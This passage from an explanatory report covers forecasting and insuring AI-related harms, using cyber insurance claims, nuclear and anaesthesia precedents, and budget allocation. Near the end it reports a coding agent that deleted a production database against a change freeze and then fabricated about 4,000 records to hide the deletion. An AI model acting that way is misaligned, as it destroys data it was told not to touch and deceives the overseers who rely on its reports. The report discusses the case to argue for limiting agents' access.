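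| 2024 | 215 | 11 | 55 |
| Average | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The model has the smaller average error only because of 2024, since the simple rule was closer in the other two years. The model's predictions were too low in all three years, which suggests it reacts slowly when growth accelerates. The test covers only forecasts one year ahead, so it provides little evidence about the model's accuracy for 2030.

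The 90% range is harder to judge because the forecasters adjusted its width until all three test years fell inside, so this isn't independent evidence that the range is accurate. Even a range that contained only 70% of outcomes would contain all three about a third of the time.

Later counts are a better test. The database logged 346 incidents in 2025, 15% more than the forecast of 302. Its editors added 257 between February and July 2026, a pace of about 510 a year, compared with a forecast of 438. The two counts may date incidents differently, and the 2026 additions include older robotaxi cases that the editors had set out to collect. The method's basic weakness is that a forecast of records is partly a forecast of what editors will look for.

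The model also contains rules that keep its forecasts from falling, so the predicted growth to at least 1,250 incidents is partly an assumption. The forecasters recommend giving priority to the categories with the largest shares, but their model doesn't estimate what an incident costs. The forecast may help the managers of a database decide how many editors to hire, but it's a poor guide to which harms deserve the most money.

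### When the past stops being a guide

All of these methods use data that are already old. Verizon's 2026 report covers breaches up to October 2025, about five months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. If Verizon keeps to the same calendar, its first edition to include breaches after April 2026 will appear in 2027.

Trout and colleagues argue that AI is changing too fast for insurers to forecast losses from past claims. They report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete without help doubles about every four months. At that pace, it has grown roughly ninefold since Verizon's data ended. New insurance markets usually begin with limited cover and expand as claims accumulate, but early AI claims may involve technology that no longer exists. A customer's risk can also change between the start of a policy and its renewal.

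Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, similarly expects historical data to be a weak foundation for modelling the most important future AI risks. Her reasons, given in Tufts Now, are that the technology changes quickly and spreads widely, and that nobody collects data on its harms in a standard way.

The argument is strongest for attempts and success rates, which a new tool can change within weeks. Loss per success should change more slowly. A supplier's payment doesn't get larger because a better model helped a criminal redirect it, and notifying a million customers costs the same however the thief got in. Past claims are still the best source for forecasting loss per success, unless AI lets criminals attack much larger victims. Murray and colleagues looked for a shift toward larger victims in their ransomware models and found no clear sign of one.

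For the other two factors, a forecaster can watch for signs that move before losses do.

| Sign | What it could change in the forecast | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of new AI models | Success rate | The test may leave out defenders |
| Accounts that AI companies ban for misuse | Attempts | Better detection also raises the number |
| Blocked attacks and near misses | Attempts | Staff have to notice and report them |
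| New claims per policy | Attempts × success rate | Small changes take a long time to show |
| Cost of closed claims | Loss per success | Lawsuits can take years to settle |

The earliest signs are the furthest from actual losses, so a forecaster can decide in advance how much weight to give each one. For example, a forecast might assume a 10% rise in ransomware and say that this will change to 30% if banned accounts that use AI to move around inside victims' networks become three times as common. Writing the rule down beforehand makes it harder to explain away bad news.

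#### How quickly claims reveal a change

An insurer with 100,000 policies and Coalition's ransomware frequency would receive about 27 ransomware claims a month. Random variation in a total is about the square root of the total, and a rise stands out once it is about twice as large as that. If frequency rises by a fraction *r*, the number of months needed is roughly

months = 4 / (27 × r²)

A doubling (*r* = 1) would be visible within a week, and a 30% rise within two months. A 10% rise would take about 15 months to detect, by which time it would have cost the insurer more than $10 million. Detection from real claims would take longer, because victims need time to report them and because one criminal group can produce a cluster that looks like a trend. Claims are therefore useful for detecting the sudden jump that worries critics of extrapolation, but poor for detecting gradual growth. An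 insurer with 5,000 policies would need 20 times as long in every case, which is a good reason for insurers to pool their data.

Once claims start to arrive, the formula for discounting old data can also blend them with an expert's forecast. Suppose experts expect a ransomware rate of 0.6%, and the insurer trusts them as much as it would trust 2,000 policy-years of its own data. That is equivalent to 12 imaginary claims. If the next 2,500 policy-years bring 12 real claims, the new estimate is

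(12 + 12) / (2,000 + 2,500) = 0.53%

If another 2,500 policy-years then bring only 8 claims, the estimate falls to 32 / 7,000, or 0.46%. The experts' initial guess has less influence as the evidence grows, so a poor one does limited damage. This works well for ransomware, where claims come in every week, but for a catastrophe that might happen once in a century, the initial guess will largely determine the estimate for decades.

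### The nuclear precedent

Insurers have priced rare catastrophes with almost no loss data before. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission released the Reactor Safety Study, often called the Rasmussen Report, which was the first full attempt to estimate the probability and consequences of the whole range of reactor accidents. It estimated one serious accident per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Insurers estimated one per 400 reactor-years, which proved closer to the truth, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025).

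American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by the time of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The chance of at least one serious accident in that time was about 71% at the insurers' rate and 2.5% at the government's rate.

The Rasmussen Report reached its figure by multiplying the probabilities of failures along many possible paths to an accident, much as Murray and colleagues multiply the steps of an attack. This method leaves out any path nobody thought of, which makes the total too low. The insurers had less detail, but they stood to lose money if they underestimated the danger.

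But insurers also have a reason to overestimate risk, because an unprofitable policy hurts them more than a policy they fail to sell. The American reactor fleet, roughly 100 reactors for most of the time since 1979, has not had another core melt. At the insurers' estimate of one accident in 400 reactor-years, it would have had about ten. Trout and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to a body that operators set up after Three Mile Island to inspect one another's plants and share incident data, with insurance discounts for good performance. The insurers' estimate was a reasonable forecast for the reactors of the 1970s but would have been a poor one after those reforms.

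Insurers' prices for covering AI catastrophes already provide a rough forecast of losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports, from conversations with insurers, that a few might cover an AI developer against catastrophes for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the policy's maximum payout. Ordinary cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the maximum payout. If the AI premium covered only expected losses, it would imply a maximum payout every 10 to 17 years for each developer. Much of the premium is probably a charge for uncertainty about the risk, so this implied frequency is better treated as an upper limit than as a best estimate.

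How carefully insurers set such a price depends on the policy. The same paper argues that insurers who sell small policies for many kinds of AI harm will mostly wait for claims and then correct their prices. An insurer that had to cover a few developers for billions of dollars couldn't safely wait, because its first claim might ruin it. It would have to study the causes of a catastrophe in advance, so its price would contain more information than one set by insurers who wait for losses.

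## Choosing which AI harms to prevent first

A budget holder needs to know how much of each harm the available money could prevent, as well as the forecast losses. Suppose a ministry has $1 million and must choose between two harms, which cost $100 million and $20 million a year. A campaign against the larger harm would cut it by 2%, or $2 million a year, and a programme against the smaller one would cut it by 30%, or $6 million a year.

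$100 million × 2% = $2 million averted

$20 million × 30% = $6 million averted

The smaller harm should come first, unless the campaign could cut the larger one by more than 6%. In general,

harm averted per dollar = expected harm × share prevented / cost

The harm that should come first can change with each million dollars spent. If a second million prevented only another 5% of the smaller harm, it would avert $1 million in losses, and the larger harm would become the next priority. Earlier spending, such as on Chubb's warnings about severe software flaws, matters for the same reason. A harm may rank low only because somebody already pays to prevent it.

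One measure can also reduce several harms. Coalition's costs per policy give a rough idea of how much loss three common measures could affect.

| Measure | Losses it could affect | Expected loss per policy |
|---|---|---|
| Second proof of identity at login | Hijacked inboxes, the transfer frauds that follow them, and ransomware through compromised credentials | $607 |
| Calling a known number before paying | Transfer frauds that deceive someone | $420 |
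| Faster patching | Ransomware through software exploits | $331 |

The table's rows overlap, because a login check and a phone call can both stop a fraud that starts in a hijacked inbox. Ransomware is Coalition's most costly threat, but the ransomware losses that patching could prevent are the smallest figure in the table. If each measure prevented half the losses it could affect, the savings would be $304, $210 and $166 per policy. The one-half rate is made up, and the evidence on how well such measures work is weaker than the evidence on losses.

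### Which protections reduce claims

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 studies that compare companies' protections with the attacks they suffered or the claims they filed. Reducing the attack surface (the systems and services that outsiders can reach) was consistently the most effective step, followed by fast patching. Some of the clearest figures come from the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, which in 2023 compared clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. Strategic Risk's *New analysis reveals which cybersecurity controls are most effective* gives the figure for patching.

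| Protection | How many times less likely a claim or attack was |
|---|---|
| Hardening (removing or locking down unneeded features) | 5.6 |
| Tight control of administrators' accounts | 2.9 |
| Monitoring of individual computers | 2.2 |
| Patching severe flaws within seven days | 2 |
| Security training | 1.8 |
| Email filtering | 1.6 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.4 |

Careful companies adopt more protections, which can make any one protection look more effective than it is. Suppose that 1,000 careful companies have a 1% chance of a claim each year and 1,000 careless ones have a 3% chance. Now suppose that 80% of the careful companies and 20% of the careless ones buy a useless product. The 1,000 buyers will file 14 claims and the 1,000 non-buyers 26, so non-buyers will seem 1.9 times as likely to have a claim. That ratio is higher than the figures for training, email filtering and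 multi-factor authentication. But if careless companies are three times as likely to file a claim, no pattern of buying can produce a ratio above three. Carefulness alone could therefore explain hardening's 5.6 only if companies differed much more than in this example.

Real data show signs of the same bias. In one study in the review, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it, although a login check has no obvious effect on how well a company recovers. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that companies that regularly rehearse their response to a breach are 13% less likely to suffer a serious incident. Rehearsals prepare staff for what happens after a break-in, but Marsh McLennan thinks they also encourage better habits. Companies that rehearse may, however,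 have had better habits already.

The bias can also make protections look less effective than they are. Banks, for example, invest heavily in security but still suffer many attacks because criminals target them more.

Multi-factor authentication cut the risk of compromise by 99% in a study of Microsoft accounts, but it came last of the 11 protections that Marsh McLennan tested on whole companies. Gaps in coverage are a likely reason. If a company protects 95 of its 100 accounts, an attacker with a password for one of the other five can still log in. According to Strategic Risk, the protection works only if it covers sensitive data, all remote logins and administrators' accounts. A company that already has it on most accounts may therefore gain more from extending it to the rest than from buying a new protection.

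A randomised trial would remove the bias, but Woods told Team Cymru that no one wants to be in the group without the protection. An insurer could approximate a trial by offering every client free help with a protection and choosing at random who gets it first. For now, Woods checks the statistics by reading forensic reports. Stolen passwords and missing login checks were the root cause of about 40% to 60% of incidents in which attackers got in through VPNs, firewalls and similar devices. Most of the others involved flaws that attackers exploited within about a month of publication. Prompt patching would have stopped many of those, but only 24% of the companies in Marsh McLennan's 2023 data patched severe flaws within seven days.

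Payment call-backs have no comparable evidence behind them. According to the review, none of its protections would stop a deepfake of an executive, so call-backs can't be among them. But call-backs are cheap. If they prevented half of the $420 annual loss in Coalition's table, the $210 saved would pay for about 31 calls a year, at ten minutes a call and $40 an hour. A small company that calls only when a supplier's bank details change may well need fewer.

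### Four AI harms compared

The records differ greatly in how much they can contribute to a decision about each kind of AI harm.

| AI harm | What the records show | How reliable they are |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled payment fraud | $592 of transfer fraud per Coalition policy, and $30 million of business email compromise that the FBI tagged as AI | Good for insured fraud as a whole, poor for AI's share |
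| AI-assisted exploitation | Exploits began 31% of Verizon's breaches and 38% of Coalition's ransomware | Fairly good for exploits, almost no evidence on AI's share |
| Sexual deepfakes | The largest group in a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children | Good evidence that the harm exists, none on its frequency |
| Errors by AI agents | Individual cases and lawsuits | No frequency and few costs |

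A company doesn't need to know how much payment fraud involves AI to guard against it. Confirming a payment request by calling a number already on file works the same way whether a criminal or a machine imitated the voice. The number should already be on file because criminals could otherwise supply it themselves, as they supplied the lawyer in Coalition's deepfake case. Finance departments can act first, and banks can question unusual transfers and freeze stolen money. Some insurers already require the call, but that won't protect private investors.

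Companies can reduce AI-assisted exploitation by patching faster and by closing login pages that don't need to be public. Closing a page also protects against undiscovered flaws, which matters more if AI finds them faster. Governments can reduce the work of patching for everyone. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* opposes a rule that companies must fix all flaws within a set number of days, because attackers never use about 95% of them. It is more favorable to public lists such as CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, which help companies decide what to fix first. AI developers can also give defenders early access to their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

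Sexual deepfakes are different because the people who could prevent them don't bear the loss. The victim has no policy to claim on, and the company that made the image tool pays nothing. An insurance discount can't change that company's behaviour unless the law makes the company liable. Tool makers, app stores and social media companies can block the images, and schools can respond to them, but a regulator or court will probably have to require some of these measures.

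Errors by AI agents have the least loss data. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions to freeze all changes, then invented about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a survey in which one in five insurance professionals said clients had already suffered losses linked to AI. That figure covers all AI, not just agents, and includes neither the number of clients affected nor the cost.

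The company that uses an agent is best placed to prevent harm because it decides what the agent can access. It can withhold permission to delete data, keep backups out of the agent's reach, and require a person to approve large payments. These steps cost so little that even a poor estimate of the harm is enough to justify them, and the backups also help against ransomware. When something goes wrong, the company may blame the developer, and the developer may reply that the company gave the agent too much access. Trout and colleagues want insurers to test agents before selling a policy and to base prices partly on the results, which would give companies a reason to limit access before a loss record exists.

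### Catastrophes and harm without a price

Some would rank harms by measured loss alone. Somebody paid those losses, so others can check them, and the ranking keeps news coverage from driving the budget. Companies, for example, worry about AI far more than their recorded claims would suggest. Many proven measures also remain unused. Pain and Romanosky cite an estimate that multi-factor authentication could have prevented four of the six largest breaches of 2024, each of which affected at least 100 million people. It's hard to justify spending on hypothetical disasters while such measures go unused.

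Claims records can't include catastrophes that haven't happened, so Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose weighing such events separately, using a method that the US Treasury developed for terrorism. Every year, the Treasury describes one imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane destroys data centers in Virginia and a cyberattack hits a large cloud provider. Insurers that earn at least $10 million from the relevant kinds of policy must take part. One earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, had an estimated cost of more than $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year.

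An AI version would fill a real gap, but only part of it. The insurers estimate what an event would cost if it happened, not how likely it is, and the harm-averted rule needs both. Suppose that $1 million would reduce the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 1%. If the chance is *p* a year, the money averts

p × $100 billion × 1% = p × $1 billion

That exceeds the $6 million from the ministry's programme only if *p* is above 0.6%. Historical data can't show whether it is, because even a century without such an event would show only that the yearly rate is probably below 3%.

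Carpenter and colleagues reply that the exercise would be useful even if the estimates were poor, because a detailed scenario shows planners which countermeasures are missing. This is convincing, especially given the exercise's low cost. They also expect insurers' discipline to calm exaggerated fears. That seems less likely, because the Treasury chooses the scenario and the insurers only price it, so even an implausible disaster would get a high price.

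Others object that measuring harm in money undercounts it for people who have little to lose or no insurance. It also undercounts harms such as sextortion, which costs its victims little money. A theft of $2,000 counts the same whether it takes a pensioner's last savings or a day's petty cash from a large company. A ministry could give more weight to poorer victims' losses, but it would have to choose how much more, because that can't be derived from the data.

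Making a decision and then working out the price it implies for such harm can be easier than setting that price in advance. Suppose the ministry could spend its $1 million either on preventing $6 million of fraud or on sparing 300 children from sexual deepfakes.

$6 million / 300 = $20,000

Choosing the fraud programme means treating each child's case as less serious than a $20,000 theft. Few ministers would want to defend that in public. The calculation doesn't require anyone to agree on an exact value for a child's case.

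Expert judgement is another way to include unpriced harm, including harms that no insurer or police force records. MIT's AI Risk Initiative has asked 272 experts to rank AI risks by severity and to judge who is most vulnerable and who is responsible. But a ranking doesn't show how much worse one harm is than the next, so using it in the harm-averted formula requires further estimates.

### A budget with a reserve for catastrophes

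A compromise is to reserve part of the budget for rare disasters and allocate the rest according to measured losses. Suppose a government has $10 million. The first million it spends on ordinary harms prevents $6 million in losses, and each further million prevents 20% less than the one before. A reserve of any size cuts the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 1%.

| Reserve | Ordinary harm averted | Given up for the reserve | Yearly chance at which the reserve pays off |
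|---|---|---|---|
| None | $26.8 million | | |
| $2 million | $25.0 million | $1.8 million | 0.18% |
| $5 million | $20.2 million | $6.6 million | 0.66% |

A reserve of 20% reduces the ordinary benefit by only 7%, because it replaces the least useful spending. It is worthwhile if the catastrophe is likelier than about once in 550 years, or 0.18% a year. A government that thinks the risk is anywhere near 1% a year should therefore keep a reserve of this size.

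The weak point is the assumed 1% cut. If the $2 million reduced the chance by only 0.01%, the catastrophe would have to be 18% likely each year to justify it. The argument for a reserve therefore depends more on whether anyone can name a measure that would make the disaster less likely than on how frightening the disaster is. Without that test, a reserve could fund whichever scenario is most vivid. Measures that also help with ordinary losses are the safest choice. For example, faster software patching at hospitals and power companies would reduce everyday ransomware even if the catastrophe never came.

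A reserve is also hard to defend over time. If the yearly chance of an event is 0.18%, there is a 96% chance that the event does not happen in 20 years, so the reserve will almost always look wasteful even if it was a good decision.

Governments are better placed than companies to hold such a reserve. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to prevent losses beyond that amount, which fall on everyone else. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that.

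### What pooled claims did for anaesthesia

Anaesthesiologists have already used insurance claims to decide which harms to prevent. In the early 1980s, they made up 3% of the doctors covered by American malpractice insurers but accounted for 11% of the money paid for injuries. *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999) describes how their professional society responded in 1984 by starting to collect closed claims, meaning those that had ended in a settlement, a court ruling or withdrawal. The society used claims because serious injuries were too rare to study at a few hospitals.

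Practising anaesthetists volunteered to visit insurers, read the files and fill in a standard form for each claim. The forms left out the names of patients, doctors, hospitals and insurers. The society paid for all of this work. By 1999 the database held more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurance organisations.

The method proved useful early. Among the first 900 claims, the reviewers found 14 in which a healthy patient's heart had suddenly stopped during spinal anaesthesia. Six patients died and the other eight suffered permanent brain damage, although the staff had responded appropriately by the standards of the time. The project's researchers suspected that ordinary heart massage didn't get enough blood to the brain in these patients, so they recommended giving adrenaline earlier.

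The claims also showed that many deaths began with breathing problems, such as a tube placed in the gullet instead of the windpipe. The society considered this evidence when it wrote standards requiring a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and a device that detects carbon dioxide in the patient's breath. Insurers then charged less to doctors who used these monitors. Turpin (1990), in *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*, lists discounts of 15% to 25% in several states. In Massachusetts, the yearly premium for participating doctors fell from $24,268 to about $13,800 by 1990.

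#### How much the project caused

Trout and colleagues report that anaesthesia deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and that many regard the project and similar efforts as a major reason. *Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries* (Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues, 2012) combined 87 studies covering 21.4 million anaesthetics and found a different timeline.

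| Period | Deaths due only to anaesthesia, per million patients in richer countries |
|---|---|
| Before the 1970s | 357 |
| 1970s and 1980s | 32 |
| 1990s and 2000s | 25 |

Deaths did fall more than tenfold, but most of the fall came too early to be the result of a project that started in 1984. The later drop, from 32 to 25, is small enough that it could be due to chance. Bainbridge and colleagues suggest that better training, drugs and techniques may explain the early improvement, though they couldn't test this with their data. Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, also concluded that mortality had been fairly stable in recent decades and that the evidence didn't support the reported decline. Studies define an anaesthetic death differently, so comparisons over long periods are uncertain.

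The claims contain better evidence that something improved. *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution* (Posner, 2001) reports that death and brain damage fell from 56% of claims in the 1970s to 32% in the 1990s. That share would also fall if patients filed more claims for minor injuries, but minor claims would have had to grow about 2.7-fold to explain the whole change. Claims from breathing problems fell from 36% to 14%, mainly because undetected tube errors and inadequate ventilation almost disappeared. Claims over difficult intubation, which a monitor doesn't make easier, stayed roughly constant. One would expect this pattern if the monitors worked.

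Even so, the monitors may have reduced claims without preventing as many injuries. The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *The End of the Crisis* (1993) suggests that a monitor's record made it harder for patients to prove negligence, and that high premiums had already driven many marginal doctors out of the field. Doctors also joined the Massachusetts scheme by choice, so those who joined may have been the more careful ones. Cochrane's *Does monitoring oxygen level with a pulse oximeter during and after surgery* found five randomised studies with 22,992 participants and describes the benefit of oximeters for patients as unclear. Those studies were too small to show whether oximeters prevent deaths, because at 32 deaths per million, fewer than one participant would be expected to die of anaesthesia.

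Cheney, who directed the project, writes that the standards might have come without it, and that closed claims can suggest causes but can't prove them. The project probably sped up the use of monitors and revealed at least one danger that no hospital could have seen alone, but crediting it with the tenfold fall in deaths would be a mistake.

### Why cyber insurers share less

Cyber insurers pool some data, as NetDiligence's collection shows, but they have no equivalent of the anaesthetists' project. Trout and colleagues describe this as a choice, since American competition law lets insurers share loss data. Insurers don't always do so because a company with data its rivals lack can price risks that they can't. Trout and colleagues argue that this advantage will soon fade for AI because the data will go out of date quickly.

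Clients are also reluctant to share information with insurers. Pain and Romanosky report that policyholders worry this could affect their future premiums and cover. They cite a survey in which 71% of cybersecurity leaders in the United States, Britain and Ireland said they might not report a breach.

The anaesthetists had a professional society that did the work, paid for it and could write standards for the whole field. Companies that use AI agents have no such body. The anaesthetists' insurers also gave large discounts for specific devices. Cyber insurers' discounts are only "a marginal incentive to invest in security", according to a paper Schneier quotes in *On Cybersecurity Insurance*. This may be partly because a monitor does much the same job in every operating room, while the value of a login check depends on which accounts it covers.

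Delays in collecting loss data are a problem for AI even if insurers cooperate. An injury took about five years on average to reach the anaesthesia database, according to Posner. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will double 15 times in five years. An AI database would have to record cases when they happen and add the final cost later.

Trout and colleagues propose several ways to start. Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, could press those companies to describe AI incidents in one standard format, and governments could protect companies from legal consequences for sharing information. Insurers could also fund a safety research institute like the one they created for cars. Rosanes notes that the lead author's company sells AI insurance and would benefit from a larger market, though shared data would also help its competitors.

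Researchers could get some of the data from government records without waiting for insurers. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* suggests publishing anonymised versions of the reports that American infrastructure operators must file under a 2022 law, along with a ranked list of the system settings that most often precede attacks. A similar list for AI agents could show which permissions most often precede a loss. If an agent at each of 14 companies deleted a database in the same way, and each company had a different insurer, each insurer would see only one case.
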